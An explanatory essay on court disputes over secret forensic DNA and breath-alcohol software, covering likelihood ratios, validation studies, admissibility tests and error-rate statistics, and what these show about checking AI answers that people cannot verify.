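# What court disputes over secret forensic software show about checking AI answers that people cannot follow

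## The programs, the legal tests and the difficulty of checking them

Probabilistic genotyping is the use of software to interpret DNA samples that several people may have left, or that hold too little DNA for an analyst to read by eye. The software weighs the DNA profiles that could have produced a sample and reports a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the sample supports the claim that a particular person contributed to it. American courts have argued for more than a decade over whether to rely on these programs, because no judge, juror or opposing expert can recompute the results. Breath-alcohol machines, which run on code that their makers keep private, have caused similar disputes. People who supervise advanced AI systems face a related difficulty when they check answers they cannot follow, and the court record is evidence about how well different ways of checking work.

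In October 2019, police searched a house in Centre County, Pennsylvania, and found a bag that held a .40 caliber gun and Hunter Anderson's ID. The trial judge's ruling, *United States v. Anderson* (Brann, 2023), places the bag in a closet near the room where Anderson slept, while the federal appeals court's ruling, *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (Bove, 2026), places it in the same bedroom as Anderson. The charge was unlawful possession of a firearm, and the case depended on whether the gun was his.

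The state police laboratory swabbed the gun and found DNA from more than one person, but could not say with scientific certainty whether any of it matched Anderson. The police then sent the laboratory's data, but no biological material, to Cybergenetics, the Pittsburgh company that makes the program TrueAllele. *US v. Anderson* (2024), Cybergenetics' own account, describes a four-person mixture in which the state laboratory had found "no interpretable results". TrueAllele calculated a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion, meaning that the mixture was 11.5 trillion times more probable if Anderson had contributed to it than if another Caucasian person had.

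Anderson asked Brann to exclude the number. At a two-day hearing, the government called Mark Perlin, who founded Cybergenetics, and the defense called two computer scientists, Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews. Brann let the evidence in. Anderson then pleaded guilty, so no jury heard the number or the cross-examination of the man who produced it. Anderson kept the right to appeal the ruling and received 78 months in prison. In March 2026 the appeals court upheld the ruling, and Bove wrote that the method is "reliable enough".

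### From alleles to a likelihood ratio

Forensic laboratories look at a few standard places on the chromosomes, each called a locus, where a short stretch of DNA repeats. The number of repeats varies from person to person, and each variant is called an allele. Everyone inherits one allele from each parent, so one person shows at most two at any locus. Perlin, Dormer and colleagues (2014), in *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence*, describe a locus called Penta E, where a five-letter unit repeats 5 to 24 times. That makes 20 alleles and 210 possible pairs. The laboratory copies the DNA many times, and an instrument plots the result as a row of peaks. A peak's position shows the number of repeats, and its height shows roughly how much of that allele was present.

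The calculation is short when the DNA comes from one person. Suppose a bloodstain shows two alleles at a locus, and that the first makes up 0.10 of all the alleles in the population at that locus and the second 0.05. A person could inherit the first from the mother and the second from the father, or the reverse, so the share of people with this pair is 2 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.01. Suppose the suspect has the pair. If the blood is his, the probability that the laboratory would see these two alleles is 1. If an unrelated stranger left it, the probability is 0.01. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, or 100.

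Analysts treat the loci as independent, so they can multiply the ratios. Two loci like this one give a combined ratio of 10,000. The kit in the Virginia study covers 15 loci, and 15 ratios of 100 multiply to a 1 followed by 30 zeros. Anderson's 11.5 trillion is about what six or seven such loci would give, far less than a clean sample from one person can produce.

A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the person contributed, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. (Bove's opinion calls a ratio above 1 "positive", although every likelihood ratio is positive.) The ratio is not the probability that the DNA is the suspect's. To get that, someone has to multiply the odds before the DNA evidence by the ratio. If those odds were 1 to 1,000,000, a ratio of 100 raises them only to 1 to 10,000. The ratio also doesn't show how the DNA got there. Reviewers at the US National Institute of Standards and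 Technology, NIST (2024), warn that a likelihood ratio reported on its own can mislead, since people shed DNA constantly and can carry someone else's from one surface to another.

### Why mixtures are ambiguous

More than two alleles at a locus point to more than one contributor, and it is then unclear which alleles came from the same person. NIST compares the problem to overlapping fingerprints. Three alleles might mean that one person contributed two and another contributed one or, as Bove notes, that three people contributed one each. Separating the contributors gets harder as their number rises, when two of them left similar amounts of DNA, when they share alleles, or when the DNA has degraded.

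Very small amounts of DNA are also hard to interpret because the copying process is partly random. An allele in the sample may fail to show up (drop-out), a stray one may appear (drop-in), and copying errors leave small false peaks (stutter) beside the real ones.

Peak heights can settle some of the ambiguity. Perlin and colleagues show a two-person mixture at the locus Penta E, with tall peaks at alleles 7 and 14, about 600 units high, and short ones at 10 and 12, about 300 units. The natural explanation is that one person with the pair 7,14 left twice as much DNA as another with the pair 10,12. TrueAllele assigned a 98% probability to the minor contributor having 10,12. About 2.7% of the population has that pair, and the ratio for a suspect who has it was 37. The hand method common at the time recorded only which alleles were present and treated all ten pairs that four alleles can form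 as equally good explanations, which gave a ratio of 4. A stricter version of the hand method discarded the locus because the two short peaks fell below its height threshold.

So the programs have an advantage over analysts working by hand, because they use information that those analysts discard. But the 98% also depends on a model of how much peak heights vary by chance, and much of the strength of the evidence now depends on that model.

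Other loci stay ambiguous whatever the software does. In *Evaluating DNA Mixtures with Contributors from Different Populations Using Probabilistic Genotyping*, Kruijver, Kelly and colleagues (2022) work through an invented two-person mixture with peaks at alleles 11, 13 and 14, which four combinations of genotypes could explain. In the table below, the weight measures how well each combination accounts for the peaks, and the last column gives the probability that two random people would have those genotypes in that order.

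| First contributor | Second contributor | Weight | Probability of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,14 | 11,11 | 0.30 | 0.0216 |
| 11,14 | 11,13 | 0.27 | 0.0432 |
| 11,13 | 11,14 | 0.23 | 0.0432 |
| 11,11 | 13,14 | 0.20 | 0.0216 |

The suspect has the pair 13,14. If two strangers left the sample, any row could be true, and multiplying each row's weight by its probability and adding the results gives 0.0324. If the suspect was one of the two, only the first and last rows are possible. He is equally likely to be either contributor, so we average the two rows' weights, which gives 0.25. The other person must have the pair 11,11, which 36% of this invented population has, so the result is 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09. The likelihood ratio is 0.09 divided by 0.0324, or about 2.78. Six percent of the population shares the suspect's pair, so a stain from one person would have given a ratio of about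 17. The mixture's ratio is much lower because the two middle rows carry half the weight and account for the peaks without him.

Gill, Benschop and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, give the general rule behind this arithmetic:

LR = [ w₁·Pr(S₁|H₁) + w₂·Pr(S₂|H₁) + … ] ÷ [ w₁·Pr(S₁|H₂) + w₂·Pr(S₂|H₂) + … ]

Each S is a genotype set, with one genotype for every contributor, like a row of the table. Its weight w is the probability of the observed peaks if that set is the true one. H₁ is the hypothesis that the named person contributed, and H₂ is the hypothesis that an unrelated person did instead. Pr(S|H) is the probability of the genotype set under each hypothesis. Any set that leaves out the named person's genotype has probability zero under H₁, so it drops out of the numerator but stays in the denominator. Each set's weight is the same in both. The program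 does this calculation at every locus and multiplies the results. *Development and validation of open-source software for DNA mixture interpretation*, a paper on a program called Kongoh, shows this step as a product over loci.

Generations of the software differ mostly in their weights. In the earliest models, a genotype set was either possible or impossible, so w was 1 or 0. Later programs added probabilities for drop-out and drop-in. The current generation, which includes TrueAllele and its main competitor, STRmix, uses the full peak heights.

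### Finding the weights by random sampling

The table has four rows because Kruijver and colleagues built a small example. At a locus with 210 possible pairs, four contributors can combine in 210⁴ ways, or about 1.9 billion, though most would fit the peaks badly. Each weight also depends on things nobody measured directly, such as how much DNA each person left and how far it had decayed. *DNA mixture deconvolution using an evolutionary algorithm with multiple populations* (2020) lists the usual ways to handle a sum this large: organize it with a Bayesian network (a map of which quantities depend on which), cap the number of unknown contributors, or sample the possibilities at random. TrueAllele and STRmix use a sampling technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo.

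Gill and colleagues describe how STRmix works. The program starts with a random guess at the genotypes and the unmeasured quantities. It then picks a locus, proposes a different genotype set there, and shifts the other quantities by a small random amount. It computes the peak heights this proposal predicts and compares them with the heights the laboratory measured. If the proposal fits better than the current guess, it replaces that guess. A proposal that fits worse may also replace it, but the worse the fit, the smaller the chance. The program repeats this until it has accepted a preset number of proposals, and it discards the early steps, when the guesses were still poor. Each genotype set's weight is the share of the remaining steps in which it was the current guess, so a set that was the current guess for 30% of those steps gets a weight of 0.30.

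Anyone with the published equations and a calculator could check one of these steps, but repeating the whole walk takes far more computation. Perlin told Brann that a TrueAllele calculation "may take a day" of computer time, because the program estimates its settings from the evidence in each case instead of taking them from an earlier calibration. The steps are also random, so a second run on the same data ends at a slightly different number.

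Defense lawyers often raise that variation in court. Gill and colleagues, two of whom helped create STRmix, answer that the program reports a lower bound meant to allow for it. They call this allowance "partially successful" and argue that other cautious choices make the reported ratio almost certainly too low in the great majority of cases. That may be right on average, but it doesn't help a juror tell whether a particular run went well, since a faulty run might also print a figure like 11.5 trillion.

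People also make choices before the program starts. Bove wrote in Anderson's case that TrueAllele's operators enter a hypothesis about the number of contributors, set parameters for how degraded the DNA is, and decide how many times to run the comparison. An expert trying to reproduce the result would need to know those choices as well as the data and the code.

### How a breath machine works

A breath-alcohol machine does something much simpler. *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (Hoens, 2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court's opinion on a machine called the Alcotest, explains how it works. Alcohol passes from the blood into the air sacs of the lungs, so air from deep in the lungs contains some of that alcohol. The driver blows into a chamber, and the machine shines infrared energy through the breath. Alcohol absorbs some of the energy, and the amount absorbed gives the first reading. A small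 part of the same breath goes to a fuel cell, where the alcohol oxidizes and produces an electric current, whose size gives the second reading. The software then converts breath alcohol to blood alcohol by assuming that blood holds 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath. In New Jersey, a blood-alcohol level of 0.08 percent is enough for a conviction, without other proof that the driver was drunk.

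To check itself before each test, the machine samples the air in the room, then heats a solution with a known alcohol concentration of 0.10 and measures the vapor. If the reading is below 0.095 or above 0.105, the software blocks the test. Operators have to replace the solution after about 25 tests or 30 days, and the machine prints a separate report after each change. When the driver blows, the police therefore have evidence that the machine read a known sample correctly a few minutes earlier.

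The check covers the measurement of alcohol vapor but not its conversion to blood alcohol, which depends on a ratio that varies from person to person. The New Jersey court accepted a ratio of 2,100 to 1 because the evidence showed that it underestimates blood alcohol in the vast majority of people, though the court conceded that it may put a small number at a disadvantage. Finding out whether a particular driver is one of them would require drawing blood.

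### The oracle problem

The gun in Anderson's case has no equivalent of the 0.10 solution, because nobody knows who touched it. A laboratory can mix DNA from volunteers and check whether the software picks out the right people, but this does not confirm the result for the different mixture on the gun. Investigators needed TrueAllele because they had no independent way of knowing whose DNA was on the grip.

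Software engineers call this the oracle problem. In testing, an oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output is correct, such as a table of right answers, a second calculation or an expert who can tell at a glance. The oracle problem is the lack of one. Weyuker (1982) gave the classic treatment in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*. Sometimes the right answer is unknown, as when a program calculates more digits of pi than anyone has calculated before. In other cases an answer exists but is too large or complicated for anyone to compare with the output in a reasonable time.

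A program's analysis of a DNA mixture is hard to check for two reasons. The truth about the sample is unknown, and no one can check by hand whether the program applied its own formula correctly. Testing the program on mixtures of volunteers' DNA can show that the formula suits real DNA badly, and reading the code can show that the program departs from its formula. Even after both checks, no person has verified the figure in a given case.

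### How courts decide whether to listen

A judge has to rule anyway, and American courts use one of two tests.

The older test, Frye, is named after a 1923 federal decision and survives in some states, including New York. It requires that the relevant scientific community generally accept the method. The judge has to find out what people who understand the method think of it, but does not have to understand it. Appeals courts in Pennsylvania in 2012 and New York in 2022 upheld the use of TrueAllele under this test. The outcome depends heavily on whom the judge asks, because forensic geneticists have largely accepted these programs, while some computer scientists have not. In Anderson's case, which fell under the newer test but raised the same point, Adams and Matthews testified that TrueAllele could not count as reliable by the established principles of software engineering. The appeals court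 answered that the relevant community is forensic DNA identification. Bove added that he could see no obvious stopping point if software engineers had a say, since nearly every science now uses software. That legal concern is reasonable, but the court's definition leaves out the profession best placed to find a programming fault.

Federal courts apply the newer test, which comes from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* and from Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Here the judge is a gatekeeper who must find the method reliable before a jury hears about it, and the side that offers the evidence has to show that this is more likely than not. Brann listed eight factors that trial judges in the region should take into account and focused on five:

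- whether anyone can test the method, or has
- whether other scientists have reviewed it before publication
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether standards govern its use
- whether the relevant field generally accepts it

All five concern the method, so Brann did not have to decide whether 11.5 trillion was the right answer for this gun. The law deliberately sets a lower standard for reliability than for correctness. It leaves the particular result to be tested in cross-examination, which depends heavily on what the cross-examiner has been able to see.

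Cybergenetics says the source code of TrueAllele is a trade secret, which is information that has commercial value because competitors do not have it. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* reports that even the government laboratories that use the program do not get its code, and that defense teams had tried and failed 20 times in recent years to obtain it. Prosecutors argued that the mathematics was widely accepted and that disclosure would endanger the company's business. Some developers of similar programs choose to make their code open source, so anyone can download it, and the makers of STRmix show theirs to defense experts who sign a non-disclosure agreement. In Anderson's case, the appeals court held that the evidence could be admitted without the defense having the source code.

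Judges who order disclosure usually attach a protective order, which lets one side see secret material but limits how it may copy, use or discuss it. In the case of Lafon Ellis, which was also in Pennsylvania and also about a gun, TrueAllele had given a ratio of 21.4 trillion. After the judge ordered access to the code, the defense learned that its experts would have to read it on a locked tablet and take notes with pen and paper. According to The Markup, the defense objected and won a copy that it could run. Perlin estimated that one person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read the program's 170,000 lines. The defense disputed this figure.

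A protective order can also require experts to get a judge's permission before using what they learned about a program in one case to testify in another. Ellis pleaded guilty, and an expert who had reviewed the code for his defense later testified for Anderson. The appeals court held it against Anderson that the expert identified no specific fault from the earlier review, and that the defense had not asked for relief from the Ellis order to present one.

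### Where AI comes in

AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that people or weaker AI systems use to supervise AI whose work they cannot fully follow or judge. The methods are called scalable because researchers hope they will keep working as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors.

Much AI output is easy to check. A traveler can look up a train time, and a programmer can often run a short piece of code to see whether it works. The same difficulty arises when someone has to rely on an answer without being able to follow how the system reached it or compare it with a known answer. This could be true of an AI model's judgment that a large body of software has no serious security hole, or of its forecast of how a new drug will act in the body. The person who signs off on such an answer is in roughly the same position as Brann, who could ask about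 the method's record and its standing among specialists but could not work out the number himself.

The two situations differ in ways that affect almost every kind of check. TrueAllele answers one narrow question, and its developers wrote it to implement a statistical model they had published, so an examiner can at least ask whether the code matches the published description. A large AI model answers all sorts of questions, and its behavior comes from training, with no written method for what it should do at each step. Unlike most users of AI, courts also have a defendant who stands to lose years of freedom if the answer is wrong and a lawyer whose job is to attack it.

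## Tests on samples whose answer is known

Most of the evidence that a DNA program works comes from known-answer tests, in which testers run it on mixtures whose contributors they already know. American laboratories must do their own validation study, a planned set of these tests, before they use a program in casework. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review for the standards institute NIST, explains that the FBI's quality standards require these studies to cover the numbers of contributors, amounts of DNA and mixing ratios that the laboratory expects to see.

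The DNA in the mixtures comes from volunteers, often laboratory staff. *Compound and Conditioned Likelihood Ratio Behavior within a Probabilistic Genotyping Context* describes a typical procedure. The researchers took cheek cells from unrelated volunteers, extracted the DNA, measured how much each person's sample yielded, and combined set amounts. They then diluted each strong mixture in steps to make a series with less and less DNA. For some mixtures, they picked three donors who shared so many alleles that no locus showed more than four, so that the mixture could be mistaken for one from two people.

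The program analyzes each mixture, and the testers compare the result with people who contributed and people who did not. A likelihood ratio below 1 for a contributor is a false exclusion, and a ratio above 1 for a non-contributor is a false inclusion. The non-contributors can be real people, but it takes far less work to generate their profiles by computer, drawing alleles at random at the rates found in the population. A few dozen mixtures can then yield millions of comparisons, and most of the very large numbers in validation studies come from this method. The number of physical samples is usually much smaller. Slides on Cybergenetics' website list the mock casework samples on which Virginia's state laboratory validated TrueAllele: 17 with a single contributor, 18 with two, 14 with three and 7 with four.

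### The Virginia study

The false-positive rate that Bove cited in Anderson's case, 0.005%, comes from the 2014 study by Perlin and colleagues, which used evidence from real crimes. Virginia's Department of Forensic Science had sent Cybergenetics mixtures from 144 cases. The company issued reports on 92 items from 72 of those cases, with 111 comparisons between the items and known people. TrueAllele supported a match in 101 of the comparisons.

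Nobody knew for certain who had touched these items, so Perlin and colleagues needed non-contributors they could be sure of. They generated 10,000 genotypes by computer for each of three populations (Black, Caucasian and Hispanic) and compared each genotype with the 101 matching items. This gave 3.03 million likelihood ratios, of which 133 were above 1.

| Likelihood ratio | Invented non-contributors |
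|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 100 |
| 10 to 100 | 28 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4 |
| above 1,000 | 1 |

That is a rate of 0.0044%, or about 1 in 23,000. The highest ratio was about 6,000. For comparison, Perlin told the court in Anderson's case that analysts who compare DNA by hand make errors 2% to 6% of the time.

The study gives good evidence that TrueAllele rarely implicates a random stranger, but much weaker evidence about real suspects. Perlin and colleagues reasoned that because false positives were so rare, the 101 matches must be genuine, and used those matches to measure how well the program identifies contributors. That is a fair working assumption, but it means the study could not have shown that one of the 101 people was innocent.

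Their test of accuracy is odder. They checked whether the match strengths were spread evenly from weak to strong, found that they were, and took this as support for the program. But a program that overstated every ratio by a factor of a thousand would show the same even spread.

### Why a stranger seldom gets a high ratio

To judge whether 133 is a lot, we need to know how often a correct program would give a stranger a high ratio, which has to happen sometimes. Take the bloodstain from one person, with a pair of alleles that 1% of people share. If a laboratory compares it with 10,000 strangers, about 100 of them have the pair and correctly get a ratio of 100. The other 9,900 get a ratio of 0. So 1 stranger in 100 gets a ratio of 100, and the average ratio among strangers is 1.

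The same limit holds for mixtures. Let E be any possible result of a comparison, and let H₁ and H₂ again be the hypotheses that the person did and did not contribute. By definition, LR(E) = Pr(E|H₁) ÷ Pr(E|H₂). Turning this around gives

Pr(E|H₂) = Pr(E|H₁) ÷ LR(E)

For any result with a ratio of x or more, the right-hand side is at most Pr(E|H₁) ÷ x. Adding up all such results gives

Pr(LR ≥ x | H₂) ≤ Pr(LR ≥ x | H₁) ÷ x ≤ 1/x

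The last step holds because no probability exceeds 1. So in a correct system, a non-contributor gets a ratio of x or more at most 1 time in x. The average ratio for non-contributors is 1 by the same definition, because multiplying each Pr(E|H₂) by its ratio gives Pr(E|H₁), and these probabilities add up to 1.

The derivation assumes that the program's probabilities are right, which is what the tests are meant to check, so it is more useful for catching a bad program than for certifying a good one. If strangers got ratios of 1,000 or more clearly more often than 1 time in 1,000, something would be wrong. The Virginia study found one ratio above 1,000, while the limit allows about 3,030.

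### Mixtures from 31 laboratories

*Internal validation of STRmix™* (Bright, Richards and colleagues, 2018) reports a much larger test of STRmix, on 2,825 mixtures whose contributors were known. The test was a response to a 2016 report by a council of presidential science advisers, which had asked for more tests on complex mixtures. Thirty-one laboratories made and measured the mixtures, with DNA from three to six people in each. Each laboratory also estimated the number of contributors by its usual procedure, without looking at the true number, because an analyst in a real case never knows it. Staff at ESR, the New Zealand institute where STRmix originated, then ran the program.

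For every mixture, the paper reports ratios for the true contributors and for 10,000 invented people. (That would make about 28 million comparisons with non-contributors, though the paper puts the total at about 20 million.) STRmix gave twenty of the invented people ratios above 10,000, the highest being 505,924 in a three-person mixture. Twenty is far fewer than the up to 2,000 such ratios that a correct program could have given in 20 million comparisons.

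The average ratio was 0.12, also well below the 1 that theory predicts. Bright and colleagues explain that the genotypes with the highest ratios never came up in the random draws. People who would get a ratio of a trillion by chance are so rare that 20 million draws will almost certainly miss them, but their ratios make up a large part of the theoretical average. The study can therefore check the program's behavior at ratios up to perhaps a million, but not at ratios in the trillions, like the one in Anderson's case.

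Most false exclusions resulted from a wrong count of contributors. Laboratories underestimated the number of people in every six-person mixture, and they correctly identified five-person mixtures only 36% of the time. If the program is set to assume four contributors when there were five, it can exclude a true contributor. Assuming one person too many usually lowered the likelihood ratios of true contributors, and it gave more non-contributors a ratio slightly above 1.

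Some false exclusions occurred because a laboratory had sent the wrong reference profile for a contributor. Bright and colleagues corrected these mistakes and recalculated the ratios, which makes sense in a study of the software. But someone who wants to know how often a laboratory's report is wrong would need to count those mistakes.

The invented people were also all unrelated to the contributors. A poster by Dinh (2025) reports tests of STRmix on mixtures of relatives' DNA, including one from three sisters. With the number of contributors set correctly, 13 of 230 comparisons with non-contributors (nearly 6%) were false inclusions. With the number set to what the mixture appeared to show, false inclusions fell to 1, but false exclusions rose from 5 to 22 out of 125. These results show how much an error rate depends on the mixtures and people that the testers choose. The counts are small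 and the mixtures were deliberately hard, so 6% isn't a general error rate for STRmix.

### How many tests a very low error rate needs

A program that passes every test could still have a true error rate above zero, because the tests may have missed its errors by chance. If the rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of N passes in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. Statisticians usually reject a value of p if it would make the observed result less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−pN) equal to 0.05 gives pN ≈ 3, so the highest error rate compatible with N clean tests is about 3/N.

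In Anderson's case, the government offered the defense a computer running TrueAllele, along with about 27,000 DNA profiles from a university laboratory. Bove treated the offer as a sign that the method could be tested, and his opinion doesn't mention any tests the defense ran on the profiles. Finding no errors in 27,000 independent tests would have supported an error rate below 1 in 9,000.

Perlin's estimate for the case was about one in 146 trillion. To support that figure by counting, testers would need about 438 trillion clean tests, which would take almost 14 years at a million comparisons a second. The highest ratio for a non-contributor in the Virginia study was about 6,000. Anderson's was nearly two billion times higher, so the study contains no comparisons near that level.

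Perlin based the estimate on the strength of the likelihood ratio. The 1-in-x limit explains why such a calculation gives tiny numbers. If TrueAllele's probabilities are right, at most 1 stranger in 11.5 trillion would get a ratio as high as Anderson's, and 1 in 146 trillion is within that limit. But the estimate depends on the same model that produced the ratio. If the model overstates the ratio a thousandfold, an error rate derived from it will be far too low.

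A technique called importance sampling partly avoids the need for trillions of tests. Butler and colleagues quote a 2024 article by STRmix's developers, which says that checking a ratio of one billion takes either more than a billion comparisons with non-contributors or importance sampling. In importance sampling, the computer draws mostly people whose genotypes fit the mixture well, then corrects for having drawn them too often. This makes it practical to check the arithmetic of very high ratios, but the correction still depends on assumptions about how common each genotype is, and the people are still simulated.

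The 3/N rule also requires independent tests, and the tests in these studies overlap heavily. The 2,825 mixtures in the STRmix study came from at most about 350 combinations of people, because laboratories often diluted the same mixture or mixed the same donors in new proportions. If the program has trouble with one set of donors, it may have trouble with all the mixtures made from them. Inventing more strangers doesn't reduce this overlap, because the computer compares them with the same mixtures.

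Human mistakes also limit how reliable a result can be. If a laboratory swaps two tubes or contaminates a sample, the software can calculate perfectly and still implicate the wrong person. If this happened in 1 case in 100,000, the chance of a false inclusion would be about 1 in 100,000, and adding the estimate of one in 146 trillion from Anderson's case would make no practical difference. Perlin and colleagues cite an error rate of 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, when two analysts read clean samples from one person. Most such misreadings would probably exclude someone wrongly. But even if only one in a thousand of them pointed to an innocent person, the rate would be 1 in 2 million, about 70 million times the estimate in Anderson's case.

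Cybergenetics received only data in that case, so the figure could not cover what happened to the swab in the state police laboratory. Anderson's lawyers did argue that the figure left out errors by the people operating the software and faults in the code. Bove found neither argument compelling, because the defense had not shown that any such error affected the result.

Proficiency tests cover more of what people do. An outside company sends laboratories material with a known answer, and analysts work through it as they would a case. Most tests use easy two-person mixtures, and analysts do very well on them. Butler and colleagues describe a recent, harder test that used a four-person mixture in which some alleles had dropped out. Participants put the number of contributors at three to five and reported ratios from 100 to a 1 followed by 28 zeros. Seven results wrongly excluded someone. Some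 of the spread arose because participants used different programs and compared different hypotheses, but laboratories differ in the same ways in real cases.

### Who ran the tests and who can see the data

The government presented 42 validation studies of TrueAllele in Anderson's case. Eight had been peer-reviewed, and Perlin was an author of seven of them. Bove considered Perlin's authorship a subject for cross-examination and gave more weight to the reviewers' anonymity and independence. But peer review is a limited safeguard here, because reviewers normally read a manuscript and don't rerun the samples.

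The STRmix study divided the work better. Its developers ran the program, but outside laboratories made the mixtures, and Bright and colleagues state that the developers neither chose the data nor removed any results. A tester influences the outcome most when deciding which mixtures to include and which surprising results to attribute to a mistake. The comparisons with invented strangers leave much less room for judgment.

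Outsiders could check such decisions if they had the data, and access to that data became the main dispute over NIST's review. NIST published a draft in June 2021 and received 63 sets of comments. The final version, NIST IR 8351, came out in December 2024, and Bove compared the two in his 2026 opinion. According to HSToday, the draft concluded that there was not enough public data to independently assess how reliable the methods are. The final version differs slightly, saying that the public data lack the necessary detail. Butler and colleagues do call probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for interpreting mixtures, provided that a laboratory has tested it on known samples as complex as its cases.

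In *Summarized Information from Publicly Accessible Validation Studies, Proficiency Test Results*, a supplement to the review, Butler (2024) counted 72 published studies, including 34 that involved STRmix and 9 that involved TrueAllele. He also found 20 public summaries of laboratories' own validations. Only one, from Virginia, concerned TrueAllele, and a privacy group had obtained it through a public-records request. Many of the summaries show graphs without the underlying likelihood ratios, and some don't give the number of samples.

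Several laboratories answered that auditors had already examined their studies, and they invited the NIST team to look at the data in private. The team declined, writing that a private look would only replace trust in the laboratory with trust in the NIST team. It also pointed out that an audit establishes whether a laboratory did the required types of study but cannot assess how reliably the method performed.

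STRmix's supporters replied with more tests and with criticism of how NIST had used the existing ones. Kalafut (2022), who had worked on the 31-laboratory study, presented a new study with 8 laboratories, 115 mixtures and more than 61 million likelihood ratios, and called it a "direct response" to the review. *Study of CTS DNA Proficiency Tests with Regard to DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Bille, Coble and colleagues, 2022) responded to the draft's count of false results in 69 sets of proficiency tests. Larger studies are welcome, but they don't resolve NIST's objection unless outsiders can examine the individual results.

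Developers can benefit from open data too. In 2021 NIST researchers ran STRmix and another program on 428 mixtures from a public collection and published every ratio. Butler recounts that this let scientists outside the project, including one of STRmix's creators, examine the work, and they criticized NIST's settings and input files. Public collections are growing slowly. *Development of Publicly Available Forensic DNA Sequence Mixture Data* (Romsos, Kiesler and colleagues, 2025) describes 74 mixtures that NIST and the FBI prepared from the DNA of 11 people for a newer generation of programs.

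None of this kept the evidence out of Anderson's case. Bove acknowledged that the final review still noted the lack of public data for an outside assessment, but he wrote that such an assessment has never been legally decisive and that peer review and acceptance in the field were enough.

### Known-answer tests of AI models

AI developers rely on the same kind of test, called a benchmark. It is a set of questions or tasks with an answer key, and the score is the share that a model gets right. The 3/N rule applies to benchmarks as long as the questions are independent and resemble the ones users will ask.

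| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million |

A perfect score on a benchmark of 500 questions is compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 167. For a service that answers ten million questions a day, that rate would mean about 60,000 wrong answers daily. A single failure on the benchmark would raise both numbers by more than half.

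Mistakes in the answer key limit what a benchmark can measure, much as mislabeled samples do in a DNA laboratory. Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found many errors in the keys of popular benchmarks and corrected or removed the faulty questions in fifteen of them. On the cleaned versions, the leading models of the time still failed some simple tasks, such as elementary-school word problems. Developers can easily blame a faulty key for the last few percent of wrong answers and miss real failures among them.

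Researchers have also tried to estimate failure rates too low to measure by counting. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues measured how likely each prompt in a limited set was to produce a harmful response. They then tracked how the highest of these probabilities rose as they added prompts, and extended the trend to larger sets. Like Perlin's estimate, this relies on a model of events that nobody has observed yet. But Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts against results from larger sets, and they report success at up to about 1,000 times the original number of prompts. For comparison, 146 trillion is about 48 million times the number of comparisons in the Virginia study.

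AI models are in some ways easier to test than DNA programs, because testing them requires no biological samples and a computer can generate and grade millions of arithmetic problems overnight. But the 1-in-x limit on likelihood ratios gives testers of DNA programs a definite prediction to check, and most answers from a language model come with nothing comparable. Benchmark questions can also end up in a model's training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. And when a developer releases a new version, the old version's good test results are weaker evidence about the new one.

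The need to know the answers in advance is the harder constraint. To show that its model overlooks a serious security hole in fewer than 1 program in 10,000, a company would need 30,000 programs with holes that people had already found some other way, so the test couldn't include holes that people have missed.

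## Cases unlike the ones tested

A known-answer test supports the result in a new case only as far as that case resembles the tested ones. A DNA sample may be harder to interpret than any in the validation study because it contains DNA from more people or a smaller share from the suspect. Another laboratory may have run the tests, with different equipment and staff. Or the analyst may have the program compare two explanations that don't fit the facts, in which case even a perfectly accurate program gives a useless number. American judges have disagreed about how much these differences matter.

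### The range established by 2016

In September 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) tried to identify the limits of what DNA programs had been tested on. It judged each forensic method by two standards. A method has "foundational validity" if studies by several groups have measured how often it declares a false match and how often it finds a true one. It has "validity as applied" if the examiner in a particular case used it properly, on a sample like those in the studies.

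PCAST called the DNA programs a major improvement on analysts' judgment. But it found their validity established only for mixtures of up to three people in which the minor contributor supplied at least 20% of the intact DNA, and only when the total amount of DNA exceeded the method's minimum. For two-person mixtures, it suggested a lower minimum share, around 10%. A mixture of three people in similar proportions is easier to separate because it has a limited number of alleles and peaks of similar height.

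There was little published evidence beyond that range. For four-person mixtures, PCAST counted two TrueAllele studies, with 7 and 17 distinct mixtures, and STRmix studies with 2 and 3 distinct mixtures. The TrueAllele mixtures held at least 200 picograms of DNA, and the STRmix mixtures held about 10 picograms. (A picogram is a trillionth of a gram, and a human cell holds about six picograms of DNA.) Geneticists typically validate an important medical test with hundreds of samples, and PCAST estimated that a laboratory could prepare hundreds of DNA mixtures in a few weeks.

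Courts had recently seen the effects of using a DNA method beyond what the evidence supported. Before the programs spread, many laboratories reported the share of the population that an analyst could not exclude as contributors to a mixture. In 2015 Texas prosecutors asked laboratories to recalculate some of these figures after a minor correction to an FBI database. In one case the figure went from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 36, mainly because the laboratories had changed how they handled alleles that the test might have missed. That choice rarely arises with a clean sample from one person. The state's public safety department then listed more than 24,000 mixture cases for possible review.

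In a January addendum, PCAST (2017) kept the limit but reworded it. The original required the minor contributor to supply at least 20% of the DNA, and the addendum applied that minimum to the person of interest instead. If three people left 68%, 25% and 7% of a sample and the suspect matches the 25% contributor, only the addendum's wording covers the sample.

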